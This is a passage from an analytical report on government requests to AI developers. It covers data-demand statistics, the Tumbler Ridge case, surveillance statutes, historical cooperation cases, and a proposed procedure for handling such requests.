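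The policy does accept one kind of informal request. A government without a court order may ask OpenAI to remove or restrict content if it writes from an official email address and explains the legal basis. OpenAI then decides whether to comply.

Anthropic also requires valid legal process except in emergencies. It asks agencies to request data directly from the customer where they can, which makes sense for business accounts. Pfefferkorn finds xAI's policy more ambiguous because it asks for a "subpoena, court order, or warrant" without specifying which one each type of data requires.

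OpenAI promises to tell users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency or a hijacked account. If a gag order expires, OpenAI tells them then. Anthropic makes a similar promise, with exceptions for legal bans and emergencies. Google's policy is to email the user first, with exceptions.

These promises matter because users can sometimes stop a demand that a company would have obeyed. The Department of Homeland Security sent technology companies administrative subpoenas, which no judge reviews, to identify people who had criticized the government or documented immigration raids. EFF reports that when a handful of users challenged their subpoenas in court, the department withdrew them before a judge could rule.

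### What the counts show

Data requests to OpenAI have risen about elevenfold in 18 months. The table shows in brackets how many requests led the company to hand over data. For 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives only the totals.

| Company and period | Account records | Chats and files | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
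| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI gave data in response to 83 percent of demands for chats and 65 percent of demands for account records. Anthropic did so for 7 of 20 demands for account records. The reports don't explain why the other demands produced no data. The company may have refused, it may have found no matching account, or the agency may have dropped the matter. The nine emergency requests that produced no data are also unexplained, but they suggest that OpenAI doesn't release data every time an officer claims an emergency.

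Google's transparency report covers its whole business and does not separate Gemini from Gmail or Search, so outsiders cannot tell how many demands concern chatbot conversations.

AI companies report the number of national security demands they receive only as a range. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025. Anthropic publishes its figure after a one-year delay, and reported between 0 and 99 for 2024.

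Companies also send the authorities a great deal of information without any demand. Federal law requires communications providers to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 such reports and received 794 government requests for user data. Its transparency page does not list the number of users it reports to police over threats of violence.

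### A warrant built on two prompts

In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) described the first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, based on court papers unsealed in Maine. Homeland Security agents had been trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. The man told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. One prompt, about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*, was unrelated to the crime.

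The agents asked a judge for a warrant for information about whoever had typed those prompts, including the person's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The government has since arrested a suspect.

The case followed the rules, and Pfefferkorn (2025) thinks the warrant was properly narrow because it described two distinctive exchanges that almost certainly belonged to one account (*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*). But the case also suggests that OpenAI can find the person who typed a given piece of text. Pfefferkorn worries about broader "reverse prompt warrants", which would cover everyone who had typed a given question. OpenAI would have a good reason to refuse one, because its policy requires enough information to identify the account "unambiguously".

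Google's experience with geofence warrants, which ask for every phone near a certain place at a certain time, is a warning for AI companies. After Google began complying with these warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026 that police conduct a search when they get a person's phone location from Google, but left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in that case was valid. A judge could extend that reasoning to chat logs, which often reveal more about a person than a few hours of location data.

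### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account over scenarios of gun violence. After a human review, the company closed the account without telling the police. Some employees had considered alerting the authorities, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI contacted the RCMP, Canada's federal police force, after the attack.

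CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, points out that Parliament had never set rules for what an AI company must do with such a flag. The pressure on OpenAI was political. Geist (2026) reports in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, summoned the company's executives to Ottawa, and that the justice minister said the government would regulate if the company did not change.

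O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, sent Solomon a letter two days after the meeting. She wrote that in June 2025 the company had seen no "credible and imminent planning", which its rules then required for a referral. OpenAI had begun revising those rules with outside experts several months before the letter, so at least some of the change apparently came before the shooting. The new rules allowed a referral even if the user had not mentioned a target, means and timing, and OpenAI would have reported the account under them. The company promised direct contacts for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back, since Van Rootselaar had opened a second account.

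In March Solomon went further and asked Sam Altman to have OpenAI recheck every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Altman told him that reassessments were already under way. The request was informal but backed by a threat of regulation, and it concerned people whom the police had no particular reason to suspect.

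Geist, a law professor, opposes a lower threshold for reporting and wants the companies to be more open about how they make these decisions. One reason for caution is that flags are often wrong. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and about a tenth of the 398,000 appeals succeeded. Most of those bans probably had nothing to do with violence, but a mistaken report to the police can do far more harm than a mistaken ban. But eight people died in a case where OpenAI's own staff had found the account alarming enough to discuss with the police, which made it a much stronger case for reporting than an ordinary flag.

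American law complicates reports to foreign police because its emergency exception covers only disclosures to American agencies. If the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, its text would let OpenAI give the RCMP a user's name and address at any time but would not clearly let it send the chats, even to prevent a murder. The company could still report to the FBI, which can warn Canadian authorities. In the letter, O'Leary attributed OpenAI's failure to alert police in 2025 to the threshold and did not mention this legal problem.

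By September OpenAI had refused British Columbia's request for the shooter's chats in the same case, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. "We should all be asking them why", said the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma. OpenAI's published policy may explain the refusal, since the emergency was over and nothing in Weichel's report suggests that the province had served legal process. The province also sued OpenAI in San Francisco for failing to alert the police, alleging that managers had overruled reviewers who recommended a referral. No court has tested those claims. Sharma then asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code, as The Canadian Press reported in *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026). A statute would at least specify which conversations companies must report.

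### Is a chatbot a communications service?

The Stored Communications Act covers messaging services and what it calls remote computing services, which store and process data, but a chatbot fits neither category perfectly.

The first doubt is that someone typing to a chatbot isn't writing to another person. The second is that section 2702, reprinted in Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*, bars a remote computing service from disclosing contents only if it holds them "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and has no authority to access them for other services. A company that trains new models on its users' chats arguably has that authority, so a user who has switched off training may have more legal protection than one who has not.

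Most specialists who have written about this think the Act applies. Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who study surveillance law, argue that Congress meant to protect data that people upload for their own use, "even if there is no second party". Pfefferkorn adds that courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, although there is only a computer at the other end. *From Prompt to Production*, an article in a Colorado bar journal, suggests that chat platforms may be both kinds of service, since they transmit messages and keep a history.

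The government seems to agree. The application for the 2025 warrant cited the Act's provisions on both kinds of service. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may simply have copied a template for email warrants, but the FBI also got a warrant for a known suspect's conversations with xAI's Grok.

If the Act does not apply, the Fourth Amendment may still require a warrant when the government demands chats, particularly after *Chatrie*. But the Constitution restricts the government, so it generally does not stop a private company from volunteering what it holds. A company that searches its records at an agency's request may count as the agency's agent, though a user would have to learn of the request and prove this. Without the Act, a lab that gave the FBI a user's chats as a favor would be constrained mainly by its own promises and by state or foreign privacy law.

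### Section 702 after the lapse

FISA has its own, wider definition of the companies that must help with Section 702 surveillance. That definition covered phone carriers, both kinds of service in the Stored Communications Act, and other communication services with access to messages. In 2022 the FISA court ruled that one company fell outside it. Congress responded in April 2024 by adding any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants.

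An AI lab that runs a chatbot has access to such equipment, so the 2024 wording probably covers it even if the older law does not. The Justice Department told senators it would use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case, but a later administration could drop that promise. No lab has publicly said it has received a directive, and the reporting bands would hide one.

The law came up for renewal in April 2026. Congress extended it twice, the second time to June 12. The House also passed a three-year renewal, which the Senate declined to take up, according to The Washington Times (2026). On June 11 the House rejected an extension to July 2, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. The next day all of FISA's Title VII expired, including Section 702, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section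 702's Repeal* (2026).

The surveillance continued because the FISA court had already approved it through March 2027, and that approval outlasts the statute, according to the privacy group EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Companies with directives must still obey them or risk fines of $250,000 a day, the amount the Justice Department proposed for Yahoo in 2008. Surveillance-law expert Elizabeth Goitein told NPR that the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge and would probably need less (Michigan Public, 2026).

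A lab that first received a directive after June 12 would have a better argument, because the transition rules clearly preserve existing directives but are less explicit about new ones. Without a renewal, the government's authority to compel this help would expire in March 2027. Agencies that still wanted foreigners' chats would then need another legal power or the companies' voluntary help. A company's legal right to hand over the chats voluntarily would depend on whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots.

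## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most cases, officials made their request in private and the public learned of it from somebody other than the company. The results varied widely, as shown in the table, which includes contracts and binding orders as well as informal requests.

| Company and request | Authority cited | Who decided | How it became public | Legal result | Staff | Public trust |
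|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph companies, 1945: copies of telegrams | Spoken assurances | Senior executives agreed, against legal advice | Senate inquiry, 1975 | Customers sued; no prosecutions | Almost none knew | Hostile hearing in Congress |
| Phone carriers, 2001: calls, emails, records | Letters citing the President | Security-cleared officials agreed | Press, 2005 | Over 40 suits, ended by Congress | Retired technician gave evidence | State investigations |
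| Qwest, 2001–02: call records | No court order | Chief executive or top lawyer refused | Press, 2006 | Avoided the suits; alleged lost contracts | None known | Known for refusing |
| Crypto AG, from 1951: weaker machines | Friendship, then money | Founder agreed | Ex-staff, 1994; leaked histories, 2020 | Criminal case dropped | Engineers found flaws; one fired | Several countries canceled |
| RSA, 2004: NSA-backed number generator | Reported contract | Not known | Leaks, 2013 | None known | None known | Speakers' boycott |
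| Yahoo, 2007: targets' email | Statutory directives | Company fought, lost, complied | Court release, 2014 | Threat of daily fines | None known | Papers backed its account |
| Yahoo, 2015: scan of incoming mail | Secret legal demand | Chief executive and top lawyer agreed | Ex-employees, 2016 | None known | Security chief resigned | Evasive denial |
| Google, 2018: AI for drone footage | Contract | Managers agreed, then declined to renew | Staff and press | None known | Nearly 4,000 signed; about a dozen quit | Public pledge, removed 2025 |
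| Anthropic, February 2026: drop two limits | Threat to use two powers | Chief executive refused | Press, then both sides | Supply-chain designation; two lawsuits | No known revolt | App downloads jumped |
| OpenAI and Google, 2026: "lawful use" terms | Contracts | Managers agreed | Announcement and press | None known | Resignation at OpenAI; about 1,000 signed at Google | ChatGPT boycotts |
| Anthropic, June 2026: withdraw two models | None, then export rules | Chief executive objected, then obeyed the order | Anthropic, same day | Threatened penalties | Foreign staff lost access | Customers opposed the ban |
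| OpenAI, June 2026: limited launch | None reported | Company agreed | Press and OpenAI | None known | None known | Little visible effect |
| AI labs, 2026: pause in cryptography research | None reported | Not known | Press, within months | None known | Reported frustration | Rumors and market scare |
| OpenAI, 2026: more reports to Canadian police | Threat to regulate | Company changed its rules | Public from the start | Province sued over earlier silence | Some had wanted to report | Ministers' criticism |

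### Who paid for saying yes or no

Companies faced mass lawsuits when they handed the government other people's communications without a document that a statute recognized, as the telegraph companies and the phone carriers did. RSA and Crypto AG sold weakened products, but no privacy statute covered that, and their customers don't appear to have recovered anything.

None of the cooperating companies is publicly known to have paid damages. The carriers paid lawyers until 2012, four years after Congress gave them immunity, and did not compensate their customers. Crypto AG's cooperation harmed a salesman, who was jailed in Iran, and, decades later, the staff of a firm that had bought its name. Most of the executives who decided to cooperate had left by the time these consequences occurred.

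Refusing usually had few consequences. There is no public sign that the government punished Google in 2018, or the phone companies that turned down the NSA's program after 2001, unless Nacchio's claim about Qwest is true. Anthropic is the main exception. The government punished it for refusing something that the Pentagon claimed not to want. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. He objected to a company setting the terms.

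Timing therefore gives executives a reason to agree. A company that refuses can lose its contracts within days, while the executive who made the decision is still in charge. The damage from agreeing may come years later and fall on somebody else. Agreeing can make sense for the executive personally and still leave the company worse off.

### What staff objected to

Staff protested most against military uses of AI, and a few people took great risks over secret access to customers' messages. A delayed launch provoked no known protest. The cryptography pause has reportedly frustrated the researchers whose work it stopped.

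Cases where staff knew what was going on make it easiest to judge whether secrecy or the request itself caused the anger. Google's employees learned of Project Maven while the contract was still running, and thousands of them objected to the work itself. In February 2026, Anthropic's employees knew what the Pentagon wanted, but they had little to protest because management was refusing it. At both companies, the reaction depended mainly on the request and management's answer to it.

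Secrecy changed what people did about their objections. Mark Klein at AT&T and Alex Stamos at Yahoo both found out about the surveillance through their jobs, after the decision had been made, so neither had a chance to argue against it. Klein later took documents to outside lawyers, and Stamos resigned.

Keeping staff uninformed can work for a while, as the weaker protest at Google in 2026 suggests. But management then learns less about how staff feel and may first hear of an objection from a reporter.

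Anthropic may also have avoided losing staff, which the table cannot show because nobody can count the people who would have left. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) pointed out that Amodei risked losing the trust of leading researchers if he gave in, because the company's promises about responsible development had drawn them there.

### Trust after the Snowden leaks

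Legal authority made an enormous difference in court. The carriers faced claims for hundreds of billions of dollars, while the law protected companies that obeyed Section 702 directives. The effect of legal authority on public opinion was much less clear.

Americans' approval of the government's collection of phone and internet data was 48 percent in June 2013 and 50 percent in July, then fell to 40 percent by the following January, according to Pew Research Center's *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014). The question covered both kinds of data at once, so the results don't show whether opinions of PRISM differed from opinions of the phone-records program.

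Public opinion of the NSA itself hardly changed. Pew Research Center's *Most View the CDC Favorably; VA's Image Slips* (2015) found that 51 percent of Americans viewed the agency favorably, compared with 54 percent in October 2013, a difference within the margin of error. Among people under 30, 61 percent viewed it favorably, although only 35 percent of that age group had approved of the data collection a year earlier. Some people evidently disliked the program but still liked the agency.

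Technology companies did worse, at least at first. We Live Security (2014), the blog of the security company ESET, reported a Harris poll that ESET commissioned in February 2014. Among the 1,691 respondents who knew something about the NSA revelations, two-thirds thought technology companies had violated users' trust and 60 percent trusted them less. But just over half still said companies should cooperate with government surveillance, and 81 percent wanted new laws to regulate it.

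These answers are consistent if people objected to secrecy and weak rules more than to cooperation itself. I would be cautious about relying on them, because the question about violated trust described companies working with the government to "secretly monitor" private citizens, which encouraged people to say yes. ESET also sells security software, so it had a commercial interest in the results.

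The damage at home also seems to have been short-lived. Gallup (2014) put the internet industry's net rating (the share of positive views minus the share of negative ones) at 27 points, down from 40 in 2011. A year later, 60 percent of Americans viewed the industry positively, the most in the 15 years Gallup had asked. Hacking and identity theft also affect these ratings, so the leaks may explain only part of the drop.

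Few people changed their habits. In a survey Pew Research Center (2015) published that March, 17 percent reported changing their social media privacy settings and 13 percent reported uninstalling apps. On a broader question, 91 percent said they had made no changes to their internet or phone use to avoid tracking, according to GeekWire.

So obeying a valid order did not protect the internet companies from the initial distrust. It probably helped them later, because Yahoo could eventually publish court papers showing that it had resisted, while the carriers could not show their letters even to judges. The surveys do not cover the carriers' exposure in 2006, so we cannot use them to judge whether cooperating without a statute damaged trust more. Complying with American law also did not protect American companies abroad, where they lost two data-transfer agreements.

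### Trust in AI companies in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have less public trust to lose. In 2025, 60 percent of Americans distrusted AI somewhat or fully, according to a Gallup poll cited in the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that only 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 percent.

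Opinion is also splitting by party. In February 2026, 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). But the share rose from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats and fell from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and Axios (2026) reports that the gap is now 12 points.

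The Pentagon dispute shows how quickly a principle can become partisan. Two days before Hegseth's deadline, a Morning Consult survey asked whether technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67 percent said yes, as did 65 percent of Republicans. Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) described the dispute itself to registered voters and named Hegseth. Of all respondents, 47 percent sided with Anthropic and 31 percent with Hegseth, but among Republicans, 14 percent sided with Anthropic and 62 percent with Hegseth.

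The two polls used different questions and samples, and President Trump attacked Anthropic between them. But general support for limits does not seem to have collapsed. In a poll taken just before the Change Research survey, three-quarters of Americans supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that favors such limits. I think Republicans mostly reacted to who was on each side. A lab that refuses a request for a popular reason should still expect to lose much of one party's support once the president opposes it.

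In the ITIF survey, 56 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. When asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, the most common answer was an independent scientific or ethics board, at 22 percent. AI companies and the military were each chosen by 14 percent.

An intelligence agency's name does not reassure people much either. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) found that 29 percent of Americans considered the NSA trustworthy and 29 percent untrustworthy, while the CIA had a net rating of minus 10. Neither rating had changed much since YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2025), when the NSA was at plus 3 and the CIA at minus 10. Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell from minus 8 to minus 24 over the same period. A lab that explains a decision by citing an NSA request can expect to put off about as many people as it persuades.

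### The cases nobody knows about

All of this evidence comes from cases that became public, which are probably a small and unusual share of all cases. A company loses no trust over cooperation that stays secret, and some of that cooperation may have done a lot of good. VandeHei writes that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and examines them more thoroughly than the public knows. The summer talks about encryption stayed secret for months, and Anthropic's agreement to cut off a telecom company became public only because of the much larger fight over Fable.

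Selection bias affects the findings on staff most. Unhappy employees are one of the main reasons these arrangements become public, so the known cases will include too many of them. If ten other companies had quietly agreed to scans like Yahoo's and their staff hadn't minded, outsiders would still have heard only about Yahoo.

The known cases also give a distorted picture of the consequences of refusing, because punished refusals make news and officials have no reason to announce that they accepted a polite no. The public learned only from a leaked draft that several phone companies had declined to join the NSA's program. Figures for ordinary refusals are missing, and the Anthropic case probably makes refusal look more dangerous than it usually is.

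The public harm from a refusal is seldom visible. If a company's refusal lets an attack succeed, officials may never learn that its data would have helped, and if they do, the evidence may be classified. The nearest visible example is Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI failed to volunteer what it had seen, although no agency had asked for it. No one can count the shootings or thefts that quiet cooperation prevented, either.

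Secrets also appear to come out sooner now. The telegraph program took 30 years to emerge, the phone program four years, Yahoo's scan about 18 months and the cryptography pause perhaps two months. But the list cannot include recent arrangements that are still secret, so the trend may be partly or wholly an illusion.

The legal findings are the most reliable, because the statutes apply whether or not a case becomes known. Nobody has the data to estimate how likely a case is to become known, so nobody can work out the average harm from agreeing to a request.

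### What is different about AI developers

Officials can gather the few frontier developers in one room, as the White House did in August. After 2001 the NSA could do without the phone companies that refused, because the three that agreed handled most international calls. A single lab's refusal can matter more if its model can do something the others cannot, which gives the lab bargaining power and also makes it a bigger target.

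Handing over model weights is much harder to reverse than supplying a stream of messages. When the telegraph companies stopped supplying telegrams, the NSA stopped getting new ones, but a lab cannot stop an agency from running or altering a copy of the weights it already has. Contract terms might help, but the lab would first have to find out about a breach.

AI developers' customers can leave more easily than a telegraph company's could. Moving to another chatbot takes minutes, and Claude's jump in downloads in February shows some people will switch over a political dispute, though the Snowden-era surveys suggest most will not. Business customers have more reason to move, because a government order can switch off a product they depend on, as happened with Fable.

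Researchers who can train frontier models are scarce and can take their knowledge to a competitor, so a handful of resignations could hurt a lab far more than a dozen hurt Google. But not all staff have the same leverage. Current and former Google employees blamed fear of layoffs for the weak protest in 2026, and foreign staff may lose access to their own work if the government tightens its rules.

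Labs also depend on the government in several ways. The Pentagon buys their models, the Commerce Department can restrict exports, and officials decide when some models are ready for release. The agency that makes a request may not be the one that can punish a refusal. In June the NSA wanted controls on Anthropic's models, and the Commerce Department imposed them. Crypto AG's founder also had an American customer to please, but no American agency could stop him from selling his machines.

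The biggest difference is that no statute covers most of what agencies want from labs. The carriers' lawyers could have asked for the Attorney General's certification, because the Wiretap Act described what it had to contain and gave the company immunity in return. No equivalent document exists for a delayed launch, a pause in research, a change to a model's safeguards or a copy of its weights. A lab that agrees to one of these faces little risk from privacy law, but it gets no immunity if customers or investors sue on other grounds, and no official has to sign anything unless the lab insists.

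## A procedure for receiving and answering requests

The law sets no form for most of these requests, so a developer has to write its own rules, preferably before the first request arrives. One procedure can handle every request, whether for a user's chat log or a change to a model. Large internet companies already follow parts of it, and the fullest published version is the *Implementation Guidelines* of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a group of technology companies, human rights organizations, investors and academics. GNI's corporate members promise to protect users' privacy and free expression when governments make demands. The guidelines mainly cover user data and blocked content, so an AI developer has to extend them to its models and research.

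### The steps

The numerical limits below are suggestions that a lab could adjust to its size.

1. One desk receives every request. Any employee who hears from an agency passes the message on without answering it, whether that person is the chief executive at a dinner or an engineer with a security clearance. Apple has one team in its legal department for law enforcement requests from all over the world. The rule matters most for staff who work alongside officials, because people who see each other every day may stop asking for paperwork.

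2. The desk checks who is asking. It calls the agency back on a number it has looked up itself. An official email address is not enough, because criminals break into police accounts. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' details to hackers who had sent forged emergency requests this way, as Bloomberg later reported. Apple's current form, the *Emergency Government & Law Enforcement Information Request*, also asks for a supervisor whom Apple may contact.

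3. The desk asks for the purpose and the legal authority in writing. GNI members request the legal basis, the name of the agency, and the name, title and signature of the official. A lab should also ask what else the agency has tried and when the need will end. If the official will only talk, the desk writes down what was said and emails it to the official for correction. The telegraph companies had only spoken promises from Forrestal and could not document them in 1975.

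4. The lawyers sort the request into required, permitted or forbidden before anyone discusses whether it is a good idea. If the law compels the lab, it obeys or goes to court. GNI accepts that no company can fight every demand, and suggests weighing the severity of the case, the cost and the chance of winning. If the law forbids the lab to agree, it refuses and names the legal process that would change the answer. Everything else is permitted, so the lab has a free choice. One letter can mix these categories, since a national security letter can compel a user's billing records but not the user's chats. Sorting first stops a company from mistaking a polite letter for an order.

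5. The heads of legal, security and privacy decide together, and the head of safety joins them if the request concerns a model. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* also advises companies to involve AI safety staff in these decisions. Yahoo left its security team out in 2015, and the program its email engineers wrote had a flaw that put users' stored mail at risk.

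6. The board reviews requests above a threshold. That could mean any request that involves weights, weakens a safeguard, affects more than 1,000 users, lasts more than 30 days or comes with a threat. A chief executive who wants to help should not be able to commit the whole company alone, as those of companies E and F tried to do in 2002.

7. Every yes expires, for example after 90 days, unless the agency asks again in writing and the same people approve it. SHAMROCK ran for 22 years after the last official who had vouched for it left office. An expiry date does little if renewal becomes a routine, though, as it did for the phone carriers after 2001.

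8. The desk logs everything, including requests the lab refused and calls that came to nothing. Each entry records who asked, what they said, how the lawyers classified it, who decided and why, and what left the building. In Ross (2026), in *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice*, GNI's program lead notes that companies that don't publish figures may not track these demands carefully, or at all.

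9. The lab tells users, staff and the public as much as the law allows. The Wikimedia Foundation promises users at least ten days' notice before it discloses their data, unless it can't reach them or the law forbids it, which gives them a chance to find a lawyer. Staff should learn which kinds of request the lab has accepted, even if they can't know the details. Transparency reports need new categories too. Ross points out that they don't seem to cover attempts to change training data or a model's guardrails, and mostly leave out cases where officials flag an account for the company to review under its own rules.

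### What Apple gave the FBI in 2016

Apple's dispute with the FBI is a good example of separating a request into parts. In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI seized an iPhone used by one of them. According to Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), the company handed over the data it had in response to subpoenas and search warrants, lent the FBI engineers and suggested ways to get at the rest. It refused to write a version of the phone's operating system that removed the passcode protections, which slowed each new guess and could erase the phone after ten wrong ones. Apple argued that the same software would work on other iPhones and that nobody could guarantee the government would use it only once.

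On February 16, 2016, prosecutors obtained a court order against Apple under the All Writs Act, a general law from 1789. Apple published its letter the same day and asked the court to cancel the order. On March 21 the government told the judge that an outside party had shown the FBI a way into the iPhone, and a week later it dropped the demand. No court decided whether the order was lawful.

The FBI had told Congress and the court that it needed Apple's help. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found that officials believed this, but that the bureau had not finished looking for alternatives. One of its technical units began calling its suppliers only after a meeting on February 11, five days before the court filing. The head of that unit knew that one supplier was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution.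 A senior engineer had run the FBI's earlier search informally and kept no record of whom he asked. An agency can therefore sincerely believe it has no alternative and be wrong, so a lab should ask who has looked for one and where.

In a Pew survey that February, 51 percent of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent said it should not. But Apple could explain its refusal fully because it had helped with everything else and no gag order applied.

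### Emergencies

A request that can't wait for the whole procedure should follow a shorter one, with time limits on both sides:

- Within 30 minutes, a lawyer on call answers and confirms the official's identity by phoning the agency.
- The official fills in a one-page form stating who is in danger, from what, how soon, why there's no time for legal process, and which data would help.
- Within two hours, the lawyer and a security or privacy manager decide, and they release only what bears on the danger.
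- Within 24 hours, the agency confirms the request in a signed letter.
- Within three days, the people who decide ordinary requests review the case and the log.

If the agency doesn't send the letter, the lab should complain to the agency's chief lawyer or inspector general and stop accepting unwritten requests from that office. Otherwise, officials have little reason to send it once they have the data. The lab should also notify users whose data it shared. Google may delay notice during an emergency but notifies users once it learns that the danger has passed.

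The same path can work for a model if the step is easy to reverse, such as switching off one feature for three days while the agency produces its evidence. The lab should never hand over weights this way, because it could not get them back.

### Classified requests

If the matter is classified, only people with the right clearance can hear it, and the agency can limit the number further. A lab that has cleared only a few engineers may have nobody present who can give legal advice or overrule a manager. US rules for classified contractors require the company's senior manager to hold a clearance but let the company exclude other directors by formal resolution. A lab should instead seek clearances for at least two independent directors, an in-house lawyer and an outside lawyer. It should begin early, since Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months.

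The lab can then tell every agency in advance that it will not consider a classified informal request unless a cleared lawyer and a cleared director can hear it. An official who can't accept this can return with legal process. The cleared directors should also ask for an unclassified sentence or two for the rest of the board, such as the type of request and whether counsel thought it lawful. Contracts should specify whether cleared engineers may warn executives without clearances about misuse, a question six senators put to three AI suppliers in March 2026.

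None of this gives the lab a complete defense. Cleared directors hear mostly what the agency chooses to tell them, and they may come to see the request as the agency does. But they can still check whether a legal document exists, whether it has expired, and whether the security team has looked at the code.

### Gag orders and canaries

A lab that receives a national security letter should routinely ask for court review of the gag, which it can start simply by notifying the government. FBI procedures also require the bureau to reconsider a gag three years after the investigation opened and again when it closes. The log should list both dates so the lab can tell the user as soon as it is free to.

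The public sees the number of these demands only as a range, and Apple complained in its report for the second half of 2017 that the law allowed nothing more precise. The cleared directors can see the exact number and, more usefully, how many people each demand covered.

Some companies have tried to get around gag orders with a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have never received a certain kind of secret order. If an order arrives, the company drops the statement, and readers can infer why. Apple's first transparency report, in 2013, said that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law behind the bulk collection of phone records. Later reports left this out, and observers could not agree on whether Apple had received an order or changed the format. A canary also works only once. No American court has settled whether the government can make a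 company keep publishing a false one, but Twitter lost its suit to publish exact figures, including zeros, so the law looks unfavorable to canaries.

A plain promise is better for informal requests, because they don't legally bar a lab from disclosing them. A lab can state that it has never secretly changed a model or handed over weights because an agency asked, and update the statement if that stops being true. If the statement is false, the lab could face a legal claim for deceiving its customers.

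### Apple's British notice

Apple also faced a foreign government's gag when the British Home Secretary served it with a technical capability notice in early 2025. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri 2026) explains that such a notice does not itself authorize surveillance but requires a company to maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, which can include removing its own encryption. The notice was compelled process, and British law forbids a recipient to reveal that it exists without the minister's permission. A company can ask the minister for a review, which involves a technical board and a judicial commissioner, and can finally appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases.

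The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud backups on the customer's own devices, so that Apple can't read them. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting from new users in Britain and announced this on its website, repeating that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" but not mentioning a notice. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, describes the withdrawal as effectively complying with the notice. British customers lost protection but could see that it was gone, whereas Crypto AG's customers went on trusting machines whose encrypted messages other governments could read.

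Apple also went to the tribunal, where the government tried to keep the existence of the case secret. The judges refused in April 2025. That August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but the *Financial Times* reported a new order weeks later. Apple's first claim ended after a "change of circumstances", and it brought another in July 2026. On November 19 the judges publicly confirmed the notice's existence. Keenan and Basri say no British court had done this before against the government's wishes. The legality of the notice is still undecided, and a hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

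In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal excluded Apple from part of the hearing, and a lawyer working for the tribunal argued Apple's side. The judgment quotes a letter from two members of Congress, who wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General and Vice President but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. An American lab with users in Britain should therefore ask early for permission to tell the US government, including Congress, and should have directors who can lawfully hear about foreign demands.

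### Outside checks

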